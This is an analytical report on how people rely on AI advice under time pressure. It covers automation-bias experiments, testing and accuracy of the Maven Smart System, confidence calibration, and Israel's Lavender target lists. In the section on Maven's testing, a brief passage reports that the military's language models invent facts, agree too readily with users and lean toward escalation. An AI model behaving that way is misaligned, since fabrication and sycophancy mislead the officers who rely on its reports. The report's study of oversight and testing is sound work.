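Experimenters can measure how often people resist bad machine advice and how often they reject good advice. They give many people the same kind of decision, control whether the machine is right, and count the answers that change. Accident investigators cannot measure these rates because they study decisions that went wrong.

### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

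The largest of these experiments used a simple version of an air-defence crew's task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own forces or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had ten rounds in which they were given 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their own or change it. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants knew only whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested.

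Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate was about 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that people with a little knowledge think they understand AI but do not yet know its limits. A short introductory course might therefore make officers more reliant on AI, although the study compared different people and so cannot show how any one of them would change as they learned more.

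The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, so many had little reason to defend their first answer, and changing it was not necessarily a mistake. The 23% therefore measures how much the advice influenced participants and can't be used to estimate how much harm it did.

In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university, using only the easier rounds, in which the visible parts of the aircraft were enough to determine the answer. Cadets changed their answer to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the civilians did so in 9.0%. When the analysis includes only rounds with wrong advice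 and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the estimates are 8.3% and 18.2%.

### Answering before the advice appears

One proposed remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) tested this on 159 online volunteers, who used a list of rules to choose a medicine for a sick alien. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. With half marks for second-best answers, the AI alone would have scored 70%.

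In the timed shifts, a clock counted down from 60 seconds for each puzzle, though people could overrun. Some volunteers saw the advice with the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw the advice and had a suggested 20 seconds to revise. A third group got a random mixture of puzzles in these two formats and puzzles without advice.

| Timed shifts | Score | Seconds per puzzle | Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong or second-best |
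|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 59% | 41 | – |
| Advice first | 72% | 39 | 56% |
| Answer first | 75% | 56 | 42% |
| Random mixture | 65% | 44 | 65% |

People who answered before seeing the advice took 17 seconds longer than those who saw it first, and the difference in their scores could easily be due to chance. A second experiment, with 316 volunteers who were either timed throughout or not at all, gave clearer results on reliance. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first were faster than those who answered first and scored about the same, but copied more of the AI's poor answers. They also copied more poor answers than untimed people who saw the advice first.

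The extra seconds spent answering first lower the total score. Based on the averages in the table, a volunteer who saw the advice first would earn about 5.5 points in a five-minute shift, and one who answered first would earn about 4. The delay may still be worthwhile if a wrong answer does more harm than a case nobody reached. An air-defence crew might accept it when facing one aircraft but not when facing twenty missiles.

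In the opening example of a drone approaching a base, only 5 seconds were left after the camera check, so another 17 seconds would not fit. But the officer could form a first judgement from the raw radar track during the 10 seconds while the tool was classifying the drone. This would add little or no time, as long as the display hid the tool's label until the officer had answered.

### Why a summary may be harder to question

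Clinicians who treat severe injuries resemble a military crew more than puzzle-solvers do, because they train to make fast decisions on incomplete information. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 of these clinicians 12 simulated cases based on real injured children, most of them borderline. For each case, the clinicians heard a report lasting 73 to 108 seconds, then had 30 seconds to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery.

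In three cases they had no AI help. In another three, a display summarised the findings as they came in and marked the abnormal ones. In the other six, the display also recommended for or against each treatment once the report had ended. A quarter of these recommendations were deliberately wrong.

With the summary and the recommendation, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times the odds without AI. With the summary alone, they were 1.26 times as high, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment did not show that adding a recommendation beats a summary alone, because the difference between the two displays could also be due to chance. Neither display slowed the clinicians down.

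The recommendations probably don't explain the whole gain. Answers chosen during the spoken report, before any recommendation appeared, were right 64% of the time in the cases that had recommendations and 55% or 56% of the time in the other cases. In about a third of the decisions, clinicians had moved on to the next case before they could see a recommendation.

Afterwards, many of the clinicians said they worried that recommendations could bias them, and twelve had ignored the recommendations. Few worried that the summary would, and one surgical resident expected it to be "pretty objective". But a summary also depends on its designers' choices. This one marked some findings as abnormal and did not list tests that nobody had done yet, so it could direct attention to the wrong finding or make incomplete information look complete.

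The claim that people question summaries less is therefore an inference from comments. Mastrianni and colleagues planted errors in the recommendations but describe none in the summaries, so we cannot tell from their results how many summary errors the clinicians would have missed.

This possibility matters for military tools because much of their output is a summary. An officer who reads "strike this vehicle" can compare the proposal with their own view, but one who sees a red symbol on a map often has no view of the vehicle yet and forms one from the symbol. Several clinicians said that a recommendation they disagreed with made them stop and think. A symbol cannot prompt doubt in this way if the officer has not yet formed a judgement for it to contradict. Designers who remove recommendations so that humans make the decision may therefore remove a prompt for doubt without correcting errors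 in the summary.

Mastrianni and colleagues suggest designing displays to show what information is missing. On a military map, a note beside a vehicle's symbol could show that no second sensor has detected the vehicle, or that it was last identified four minutes ago.

### Showing the state of the world

Another remedy is to show people the conditions that the advice depends on. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, tested this in two experiments, each with 90 online volunteers who decided, with no time limit, whether to land a probe on Mars. All of them saw six charts that scored a proposed flight path on measures such as speed and heating. Some also saw the underlying conditions: the positions of navigation satellites, the dust storms and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. All the volunteers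 made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again.

In one experiment the AI was always right, and in the other it was right 60% of the time. When the unreliable AI was wrong, agreement with it fell towards 40% among volunteers who saw the state of the world. The researchers also made some volunteers grade each chart of scores as good, bad or doubtful, but this had no significant effect. With the reliable AI, final agreement was around 90% whether or not volunteers saw the state of the world, so there was no sign that seeing it made them reject good advice.

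The result depends on how the AI failed. It gave wrong advice in certain weather, and the screen showed the weather, so volunteers could learn when to distrust it. The extra information was also correct. If a false weather report had reached both the volunteers and the AI, the extra screens could not have exposed this common-cause error.

Even when volunteers could see the state of the world, they followed about four in ten wrong recommendations. They also reported more effort and mental demand. Nobody timed them, so the experiment cannot show whether the benefit would remain under a 30-second limit.

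### Good advice that people reject

People also reject advice that they should follow. In the clinicians' experiment, clinicians had already given 66 wrong answers when they saw correct recommendations, and they corrected only 15. They had also given 31 right answers before seeing wrong recommendations, and they abandoned only 2. Committing to an answer early made them less likely to follow advice, whether it was good or bad.

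Time pressure strengthens this effect. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two earlier experiments in which people moved further from their starting point when they had more time. In one, by Rastogi and colleagues, the starting point was the AI's prediction, and extra time helped people correct it when it was wrong. In the other, by Cao and colleagues, the starting point was the person's own answer, and extra time made people more willing to accept the AI's answer. Rushed people tend to stay with whichever answer came first, so making them answer before they see the AI's prediction means they are more likely to keep their own mistakes and less likely to keep the AI's.

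The West Point study reports much higher rates of under-use. Cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of the rounds counted and civilians in 45.1%, with no significant difference between them. These figures are probably too high. The study says it counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but its totals are close to the expected number of all easier rounds with AI advice. For the civilians, that number would be 702 people × 5 rounds × 4/9 (the share with AI advice), or 1,560, and the study counts 1,592. If the study did count all of these rounds, many of the people recorded as rejecting good advice had already chosen the right answer and had nothing to change.

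Rejecting some of a tool's advice can lead to more wrong decisions than accepting all of it. Suppose a tool is right in 95 of 100 cases, and an officer rejects four of the five wrong recommendations but also 19 of the 95 right ones. If the officer's own judgement is right in 60% of those 23 rejected cases, about 90 of the 100 final decisions will be right, compared with 95 if the officer had accepted every recommendation.

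The officer would do better to check when in doubt. If the officer spent 25 seconds looking through another camera in each of the 23 doubtful cases, and this always gave the right answer, 99 of the 100 decisions would be right and the checks would take less than ten minutes in total. These experiments did not test this option, because participants could not ask for another source when they had doubts.

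Sometimes the right procedure is not to intervene. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during the launch, because the flight computer sets the climb more safely than they can. Kahn argues that putting a person in front of a machine does not in itself reduce the risk, and that armed forces can do more through testing, procedures and training.

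### Military trials: plans made faster, errors not counted

The US Air Force has tested AI planning tools with serving operators in a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second, in 2025, the tools had to propose which aircraft and weapons should attack a set of targets. According to Breaking Defense (2025), human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds.

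Some of the AI's plans would not have worked. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* describes one that called for infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather. The official account, Air University's *Air Force Experiments with AI Boosts Battle Management Speed Accuracy*, reports that the software was as accurate as humans. It also reports that one algorithm's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and that a single adjustment would have raised this above 90%.

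The third trial compared the quality of human and machine plans more directly. DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, also an official account, reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce plans, of which 48% were workable. The tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were workable. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that at least one of the tools made fewer errors than the human planners. But the simulation did not fully include weather, and staff added weather effects by hand, so the 97% is only limited evidence that the tool would avoid the kind of mistake seen in the second trial.

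These figures measure the machine's speed and the quality of its plans, but not how well people checked those plans. DVIDS reports that operators came to trust the tools more, and quotes one who called some of the output "80% solutions", but it doesn't say how many flawed plans operators caught or how many good ones they rejected. Growing trust may be justified if the plans are better than the operators' own, but it could also make operators less likely to catch the remaining errors.

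The speed leaves time for checking. If a tool produces ten plans in eight seconds instead of three in 16 minutes, staff could spend about 95 seconds checking each plan and still finish no later than before. If they ask for far more plans, they no longer have time to check each one. Air University reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour. At one minute per solution, one person would need 100 hours to check 6,000.

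Trials in 2026 have not yet settled how people use machine advice when time is short. The Air Force reported faster decisions after a two-week experiment in May but was still analysing the data in July (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a later exercise that measured operators' workload. The US Army is developing a planning tool for small units, and *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) lists as future work a test of how much time and mental effort the tool demands of leaders.

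### What the remedies gain and what they cost

| Remedy | Measured effect | Cost during the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Answer before seeing the advice | Copying of poor advice 14 percentage points lower | 17 seconds |
| Say how well tested the adviser is | More changed answers for a well-tested adviser | Not measured; a sentence to read |
| Show the state of the world | Agreement with wrong advice fell towards 40% | Not measured; more mental effort |
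| Insert deliberate errors | Not tested in these experiments | Time to find and clear each error |
| Train the users | Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians | None; the time goes into training beforehand |

In the West Point study, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still in testing, while the matched civilians hardly distinguished between them. The experimenters made the advice right equally often under both descriptions, so the cadets were responding to a label that carried no information, although the study interprets their response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying on such a label would help cadets in the field if it were accurate, but would mislead them if it came from tests in different conditions.

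A confidence score for each output might be more useful, but these studies did not test one separately. Some doctors who helped design the medical display found a label such as "medium risk" hard to act on because it did not tell them whether to treat the patient. Corbett notes that the Army's command systems have no effective way to show uncertainty.

Deliberate errors planted in a tool's output are meant to keep people alert when the tool is nearly always right. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in the West Point study, indirectly supports the idea. They found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a tool is wrong once in 1,000 outputs and an operator reviews 50 per watch, the operator will encounter a real error about once in 20 watches. Adding one planted error per watch would make errors about 21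 times as common.

Planting errors is risky. In November 1979, a test scenario reached a live display and set off a nuclear alarm. Planted errors are safest in a simulator. On a live system, the software would have to withdraw each one before anyone could act on it, and someone would have to make sure that a real warning could not be dismissed as another test.

Training takes no time during the decision, but it may not explain the cadets' better results, because nobody assigned people to West Point at random. The cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians, and they took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. The statistical model adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but could not adjust for motivation or for whatever made the cadets choose a military career. To test the training itself, researchers would need to give it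 to half of a group of similar recruits and compare the two halves.

### How far these people stand in for trained crews

Horowitz and Kahn argued that members of the public were suitable participants because junior personnel would do this kind of identification, and there was no reason to expect them to differ from civilians. The West Point comparison weakens that argument, since cadets made the error less than half as often as civilians of similar age and education. The cadets were not crews either, since they were about 22 and had not yet served as officers. The study recommends repeating the experiment with sergeants and mid-career officers.

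The clinicians had the most relevant expertise, but each worked alone at a computer, and no patient was at risk. Members of a Patriot or Aegis crew work under orders and hear one another talk, and their own lives may be at stake. The experiments do not show whether a team catches more errors than one person or, as on the *Vincennes*, makes a mistake seem certain by repeating it.

The largest difference between these experiments and field use may be how often the machine is wrong. In the experiments with imperfect advice, between a quarter and a half of it was wrong or second-best, so participants were often reminded to be careful. A fielded tool may go for weeks without an obvious error. If Lyell and Coiera's finding holds for crews, they will catch a smaller share of errors than the participants did.

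Researchers use high error rates because studying rare errors would take too many decisions. If a tool is wrong once in 1,000 outputs, they would need about 100,000 decisions to observe 100 errors. The clinicians' experiment recorded 816. Armed forces could collect 100,000 decisions over time by planting rare errors in the simulator exercises that crews already do. They could record how many errors each crew catches, how many correct outputs it rejects and how many seconds it takes to decide.

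## The Maven Smart System: what testing before use can show

The experimenters in those studies could count mistakes because they had decided beforehand which advice would be wrong. Officers in a real targeting cell may not learn for days, if ever, whether an output was right, so they rely on what testers found before the software went into use.

The best-documented case is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting, which American forces used in the 2026 war with Iran. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Google worked on the project at first but let its contract lapse after employees protested. The data company Palantir built the current platform. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS, puts the number of users at roughly 80,000.

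### What Maven takes in and where people approve

Maven combines drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals, documents and social media posts on one map. US officials have spoken of more than 150 data sources (Manson 2026, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*). CSIS puts the number at 179 for 2024 and says it has risen since. Several of these feeds may carry the same satellite image, so they are not all independent checks.

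Image-recognition models search the video and satellite pictures and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Training one model can take 10,000 correctly labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book on the project. Early versions processed each video frame separately, so a box flickered when the model missed the object in some frames, which operators found distracting. A steady box is easier to watch, but it hides a sign that the detection is uncertain.

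Language models, added later, let users ask questions in ordinary words, work through uploaded documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Anthropic's model Claude as an add-on that helps people use Maven's other parts and does not itself recommend targets. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) describes a larger role, in which commanders use the combined system to list targets and rank them by importance. These two roles need different tests. If the model only fetches a record, a tester can compare its answer with that record, but there is no reference answer for a ranking by importance.

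In one program, a user can confirm or reject the software's label, select the target, compare the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and then order the attack. Manson said in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the developers counted six points in the process where people made decisions. With Maven, computers took over three of them, and at a fourth the person became a supervisor. Manson's reporting on this dates from 2023 and 2024. A commander still makes the final decision to strike.

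The same work used to take eight or nine separate systems, with people copying detections from one to the next. This was slow and could introduce errors, but each transfer also gave another person a chance to notice something odd about the detection.

### The time Maven saves

Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). If targets were processed one at a time around the clock, that would be one every 86 seconds before and one every 17 seconds after. But many teams work at once, and planners choose some targets long before a war, so these averages don't show how long anyone spent checking. Manson told Hendrix that to judge this, the public would need to know how long the military spends on each decision and how many sources it uses to corroborate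 each target.

It is also unclear how much of the pace in Iran was due to AI. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But Manson reports that US Central Command head Admiral Brad Cooper described the assault as nearly double the scale of the one that opened the Iraq war in 2003. By that comparison, US forces managed about half as much in 2003 without Maven.

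The military's main argument is that faster screening leaves more time for checking. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a Central Command spokesman, told Manson that AI does the initial screening of incoming data so that human analysts can focus on higher-level analysis and verification. This argument has considerable merit. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven until 2021, has said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. In an eight-hour shift, that leaves about 14 minutes for analysis. Software that halved the gathering time would free almost four hours.

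Commanders can use those hours for checking or for more targets, or they can cut staff. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) studied the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed Maven's targeting tools in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. With about 20 people, the corps matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. By Cukor's ratio, 2,000 people would spend 3% of their time on analysis, which is the full-time work of 60 analysts. Twenty people could not do that much analysis even if software did all the gathering. Cukor was speaking loosely and not about that cell, so this is only a rough indication, but it suggests that the corps cut some human analysis as well as clerical work.

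Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. If 20 people split these equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. That is long enough to look at a second image already in Maven, but not to send a drone to take a new one.

Manson's book describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but later came round to it. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, quotes the officer's account of rapidly agreeing with it: "Accept. Accept. Accept." According to GZERO Media, the targeter had little idea why the software had flagged each object.

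This is one person's story, and it doesn't show that any of the accepted targets were wrong. If the targeter looked at every image and the boxes were right, accepting them quickly was sensible. To judge the targeter's checking, we would need the share of wrong boxes the targeter rejected, which the Army has not published. Probasco, by contrast, found that soldiers in the corps noticed when a change in the weather made an algorithm less accurate and got its developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw their accuracy fall. They could do so because they saw the images as well as the boxes. An officer who receives only a ranked list would have much less information for spotting errors.

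### Published accuracy figures

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven became public in 2024 and are now out of date. The software correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for analysts of the 18th Airborne Corps, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions such as snow. Manson has since given figures for other places, in the book and in an interview with The Wire China.

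| Who or what identified the objects | Correct | Errors per 1,000 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Human analysts, 18th Airborne Corps (published 2024) | 84% | 160 |
| Maven (published 2024) | About 60% | 400 |
| Maven in bad conditions (published 2024) | Below 30% | More than 700 |
| Maven models in Afghanistan | 70% | 300 |
| Maven models in the Philippines | 30% or lower | 700 or more |
| Maven models in Ukraine, before retraining | 10–30% | 700–900 |

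The rows come from different models and tests, so they do not show a trend over time. The human figure is also an unreliable basis for comparison. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to judge whether algorithms were better or worse than people because it had no baseline for human performance. The team also objected that the comparison was unfair, since software can search far more ground than any analyst. CSIS cites an estimate from the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images.

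Maven is probably much better now. CSIS reports that by all accounts its performance has improved dramatically since 2024, and image recognition generally has advanced a lot. But the Pentagon has not published a newer overall score, and Manson's findings on the models for Chinese warships are mixed. In a recent demonstration, one model could recognise a Chinese destroyer. But a little sea spray could interrupt tracking on a drone boat with a single camera, and Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was "not where anyone would want it to be".

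A rate of correct identification also leaves out false detections, where Maven draws a box around something that is not a target. *The world this wiki*, a secondary source, reports about ten incorrect detections per square kilometre in Ukraine long after Maven arrived there. If that figure is right and analysts are searching 100 square kilometres containing 50 enemy vehicles, then at a 60% success rate Maven would find 30 of the vehicles and also draw about 1,000 false boxes. Only about 3% of the boxes would contain a real target.

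Suppose that an analyst reviews every box and judges 84% of them correctly, whether real or false. That leaves about 25 real targets and 160 false ones, so 14% are real. If a second check is just as accurate and makes unrelated errors, about 21 real targets and 26 false ones remain, so 45% are real. At 30 seconds a box, the first review alone would take one analyst more than eight hours, though a careful analyst might throw out the obvious mistakes much faster. These conditions are invented, but screening of this quality is useful only if someone does the verification that Hawkins described.

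Reviewing Maven's boxes can't reveal the 20 vehicles it missed, because those vehicles have no boxes. A missed vehicle mainly endangers the attacker's own forces, while a false box mainly endangers the people inside it. If testers report both only as "errors", a commander can't weigh one risk against the other.

### When conditions change

A test score is an average over the images in the test. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on clear ground and 30% of the time on snow. If nine-tenths of the test images show clear ground and the rest show snow, the overall score is 66%, which is more than twice the accuracy an operator would get in snow.

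Maven's developers encountered this kind of distribution shift repeatedly. They had trained the first models largely on drone video of the Middle East. In the Philippines the background was green and the objects were different. In Ukraine the models could not recognise objects in snow. They also could not tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret, so they were useless for judging whether an attack had worked.

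To restore accuracy, the Americans collected satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had the software companies retrain their models, sometimes overnight, as Manson recounts in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). Accuracy recovered, but only after the war had begun. An army can't collect images of an enemy's columns in the snow until the columns are there, so its tools may be least accurate in the first days of a war, when the army knows least about what it is looking at.

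Testers can reduce the danger by scoring a model separately under each condition and including those scores with the software. Maven would often have the season, sensor and camera angle for a new image. If testers had never tried a model on near-vertical views, the display could mark its labels as untested whenever the camera pointed almost straight down. Unlike many runtime monitors, this rule needs no machine learning, but it works only for changes in conditions that somebody thought to list.

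### Ninety per cent confident and 25 per cent right

In December 2021, US Air Force Major General Daniel Simpson described a recent test in which a change of camera angle caused an experimental target-recognition program to fail. The test did not involve Maven, but it is one of the few military failures of this kind that an official has described in public. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program had performed well on slanted views from one sensor, which was searching for a lone surface-to-surface missile. When testers gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time, while its confidence was 90%.

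The tool's confidence worried Simpson more than its accuracy. A tool that is right a quarter of the time is still usable if it reports 25% confidence, because an operator will look elsewhere. This tool's high confidence gave the operator no reason to do that. If 1,000 labels each carry a 90% score, about 100 should be wrong, but at the accuracy Simpson described, 750 would be.

Engineers call a model calibrated if its scores match its success rate. To test this, they sort many labels by score and count how many in each group are right. They can often correct a model that is consistently overconfident by rescaling its scores. But both steps need images with known answers, and the result holds only for conditions like those in the images. The Air Force program may have been well calibrated for slanted views and then become badly wrong when the view changed.

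This undermines any firing rule that relies on the score. With a 90% threshold, the attack would have been allowed on a score just above it, even though the actual chance of a correct label was closer to one in four. Raising the threshold doesn't help much if the score is a poor guide to whether the label is correct, because wrong labels may score as highly as right ones.

A well-calibrated model may still not help an operator find its errors. A model that is right 60% of the time and gives every label a score of 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help an operator pick out the 400 wrong labels in 1,000. For the scores to help, the model has to give wrong labels lower scores than right ones, which has to be tested separately.

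### What 300 trials without an error can prove

As a tool improves, its remaining errors become harder to measure. Suppose testers try it 300 times and it makes no mistakes. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of that happening is

**(1 − p)³⁰⁰**

A tool with a 1% error rate would have a 0.99³⁰⁰ chance, or about 5%, of passing the whole test. At the usual 95% confidence level, a pass therefore lets testers rule out error rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately this limit.

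| Trials without an error | Highest error rate still plausible | Wrong outputs per day at that rate, with 1,000 outputs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every ten days |

A perfect score in 300 trials is compatible with ten wrong targets a day at the pace of the first day in Iran, and with 130 wrong targets among the 13,000 that Klare reports for the first 38 days. The true error rate may be far lower than the limit in the table.

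The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. At 30 frames a second, 300 frames of video last ten seconds and may show only one lorry, so they count for little more than one trial. The upper limit on the error rate is also higher for conditions that few trials covered. If only 15 of the 300 trials took place in snow, and all 15 went well, an error rate of 18% in snow is still plausible.

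Retraining weakens the evidence further, because 3,000 successful trials of last month's model did not test the retrained one. Developers can quickly rerun the old tests on stored images, but to test the new version on the snow or the tank type that prompted the retraining, someone has to collect and label new images. Labelling has been a weak point since the start of Project Maven, when bored volunteers from the armed services sometimes wrote expletives on the images. The agency that oversees part of the project now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

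The quick retraining that fixed Maven in Ukraine left less time to test each new version. It was probably still the right choice, since a barely tested model was unlikely to do worse than one that was right 10% of the time. The choice is harder when the current model works well and the new one is expected to be only slightly better.

### How the Army tested Maven

The 18th Airborne Corps worked in 90-day cycles of development, testing, feedback and release, timed to coincide with its exercises. Probasco reports that the exercises began with simple simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. A separate contractor, the MORSE Corporation, tested the algorithms continuously, so the companies that made them were not the only ones testing them.

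Unlike a laboratory test of the software, an exercise tests the soldiers and the software together, and somebody knows what each practice target is. It could provide the numbers missing from the account of the "accept" clicks, such as how many wrong boxes a crew rejects when it is in a hurry. But an exercise uses friendly terrain and whatever vehicles the Army can supply, so the results apply to another country only to the extent that the two places look alike.

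The Pentagon has not published accuracy figures for Maven's language models. Manson told GZERO Media that the military knows they can invent facts, agree too readily with the user and lean towards escalation, but does not yet have adequate fixes. The models may also be replaced. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, which obliges contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and Anthropic went to court. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since agreed to supply models for classified networks. Any model that replaces Claude in Maven needs its own tests, even if the screen looks the same to the user.

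### Who has to test what

Several American rules are relevant to a system like Maven, but none fits it well. The oldest requires operational testing, in which ordinary troops use new equipment under realistic conditions. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees these tests for major programmes and reports to Congress. By law, a major weapon programme must complete them before full production. Software that changes every 90 days has no comparable point by which testing must be complete. The Director's office has also shrunk since May 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size.

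Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous testing only for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and it is unclear whether Maven counts as one. General Chris Donahue, who led the 18th Airborne Corps when it began using Maven to help Ukraine, agreed wholeheartedly that Maven was a weapons system, according to Kraus. The directive also calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Manson, speaking to Hendrix, took this to mean something closer to supervision than to the "human in the loop" that military leaders often promise.

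The Pentagon's 2021 responsible-AI tenets apply to decision-support tools. They call for verification and real-time monitoring, among other things, but have little force. Alissa Czyz, who directed a Government Accountability Office (GAO) review of the tenets, told KJZZ that they are a memo, not a department instruction (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

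For that review, published on 14 October 2026, GAO surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. Some projects were at an early stage, which may excuse part of this, and ten projects are too few to judge the rest by. The three "don't know" answers are still troubling, because monitoring in the field is how the Army would discover that conditions no longer matched those in its tests.

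Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the division responsible for these tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April. Its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. The division belongs to the Chief Digital and AI Office, which in March 2026 received orders to take over all of Maven as it became a permanent programme with its own place in the budget.

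Meanwhile, speed has become official policy. In a January 2026 memo, the Pentagon said it would become an "AI-first" fighting force, and ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* (2026) describes the department's AI strategy for the year as prioritising speed. GAO does not think this has to conflict with testing. It argued that responsible practices help the military adopt AI faster, and the Pentagon agreed with its recommendations to address the staffing shortage and give the council a formal charter. Maven's history gives GAO's argument some support. The soldiers who first used its algorithms in Somalia disconnected them because they worked so badly, and a failure like that can delay a tool's adoption by years.

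British rules, as written, are broader. JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive of November 2024, covers AI throughout defence, not only in weapons, from design to retirement. NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, which the allies adopted in 2021, call for testing within well-defined uses over a system's whole life. These are commitments by governments, and NATO has no inspectorate to enforce them. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025. If NATO follows its principles, it will test that version for the tasks its headquarters face, such as finding vehicles in a Baltic winter, and not rely only on good results from an American exercise in North Carolina.

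## Target lists in Gaza: twenty seconds per name and checks by sample

Tests on stored images or practice ranges can miss the conditions of a real war. An army can instead check a random sample of a tool's output during the war and use the result to approve or reject the rest. Israeli intelligence reportedly did this in October 2023 with Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza as suspected militants.

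The account comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site Local Call. In it, six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers describe how they used AI to generate targets. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny much of what they said.

### How names reached the list

Developers trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. Lavender then looked for the same characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave nearly everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The head of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, had outlined such a machine in a 2021 book. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months could raise a person's score. Officers chose a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target.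 At its longest, the list of potential targets had 37,000 names.

Another system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposes buildings as targets. +972 Magazine's *'A mass assassination factory'* quotes former chief of staff Aviv Kochavi as saying that the army once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and the machine produced 100 in a day.

About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that it had classified 90% of them correctly. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., spent about 20 seconds on each junior suspect and checked only that the person was a man, for instance by listening to his voice. The army assumed the armed groups had no women in their ranks. An estimate of civilian harm followed, and other software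 alerted officers when the suspect entered his family home.

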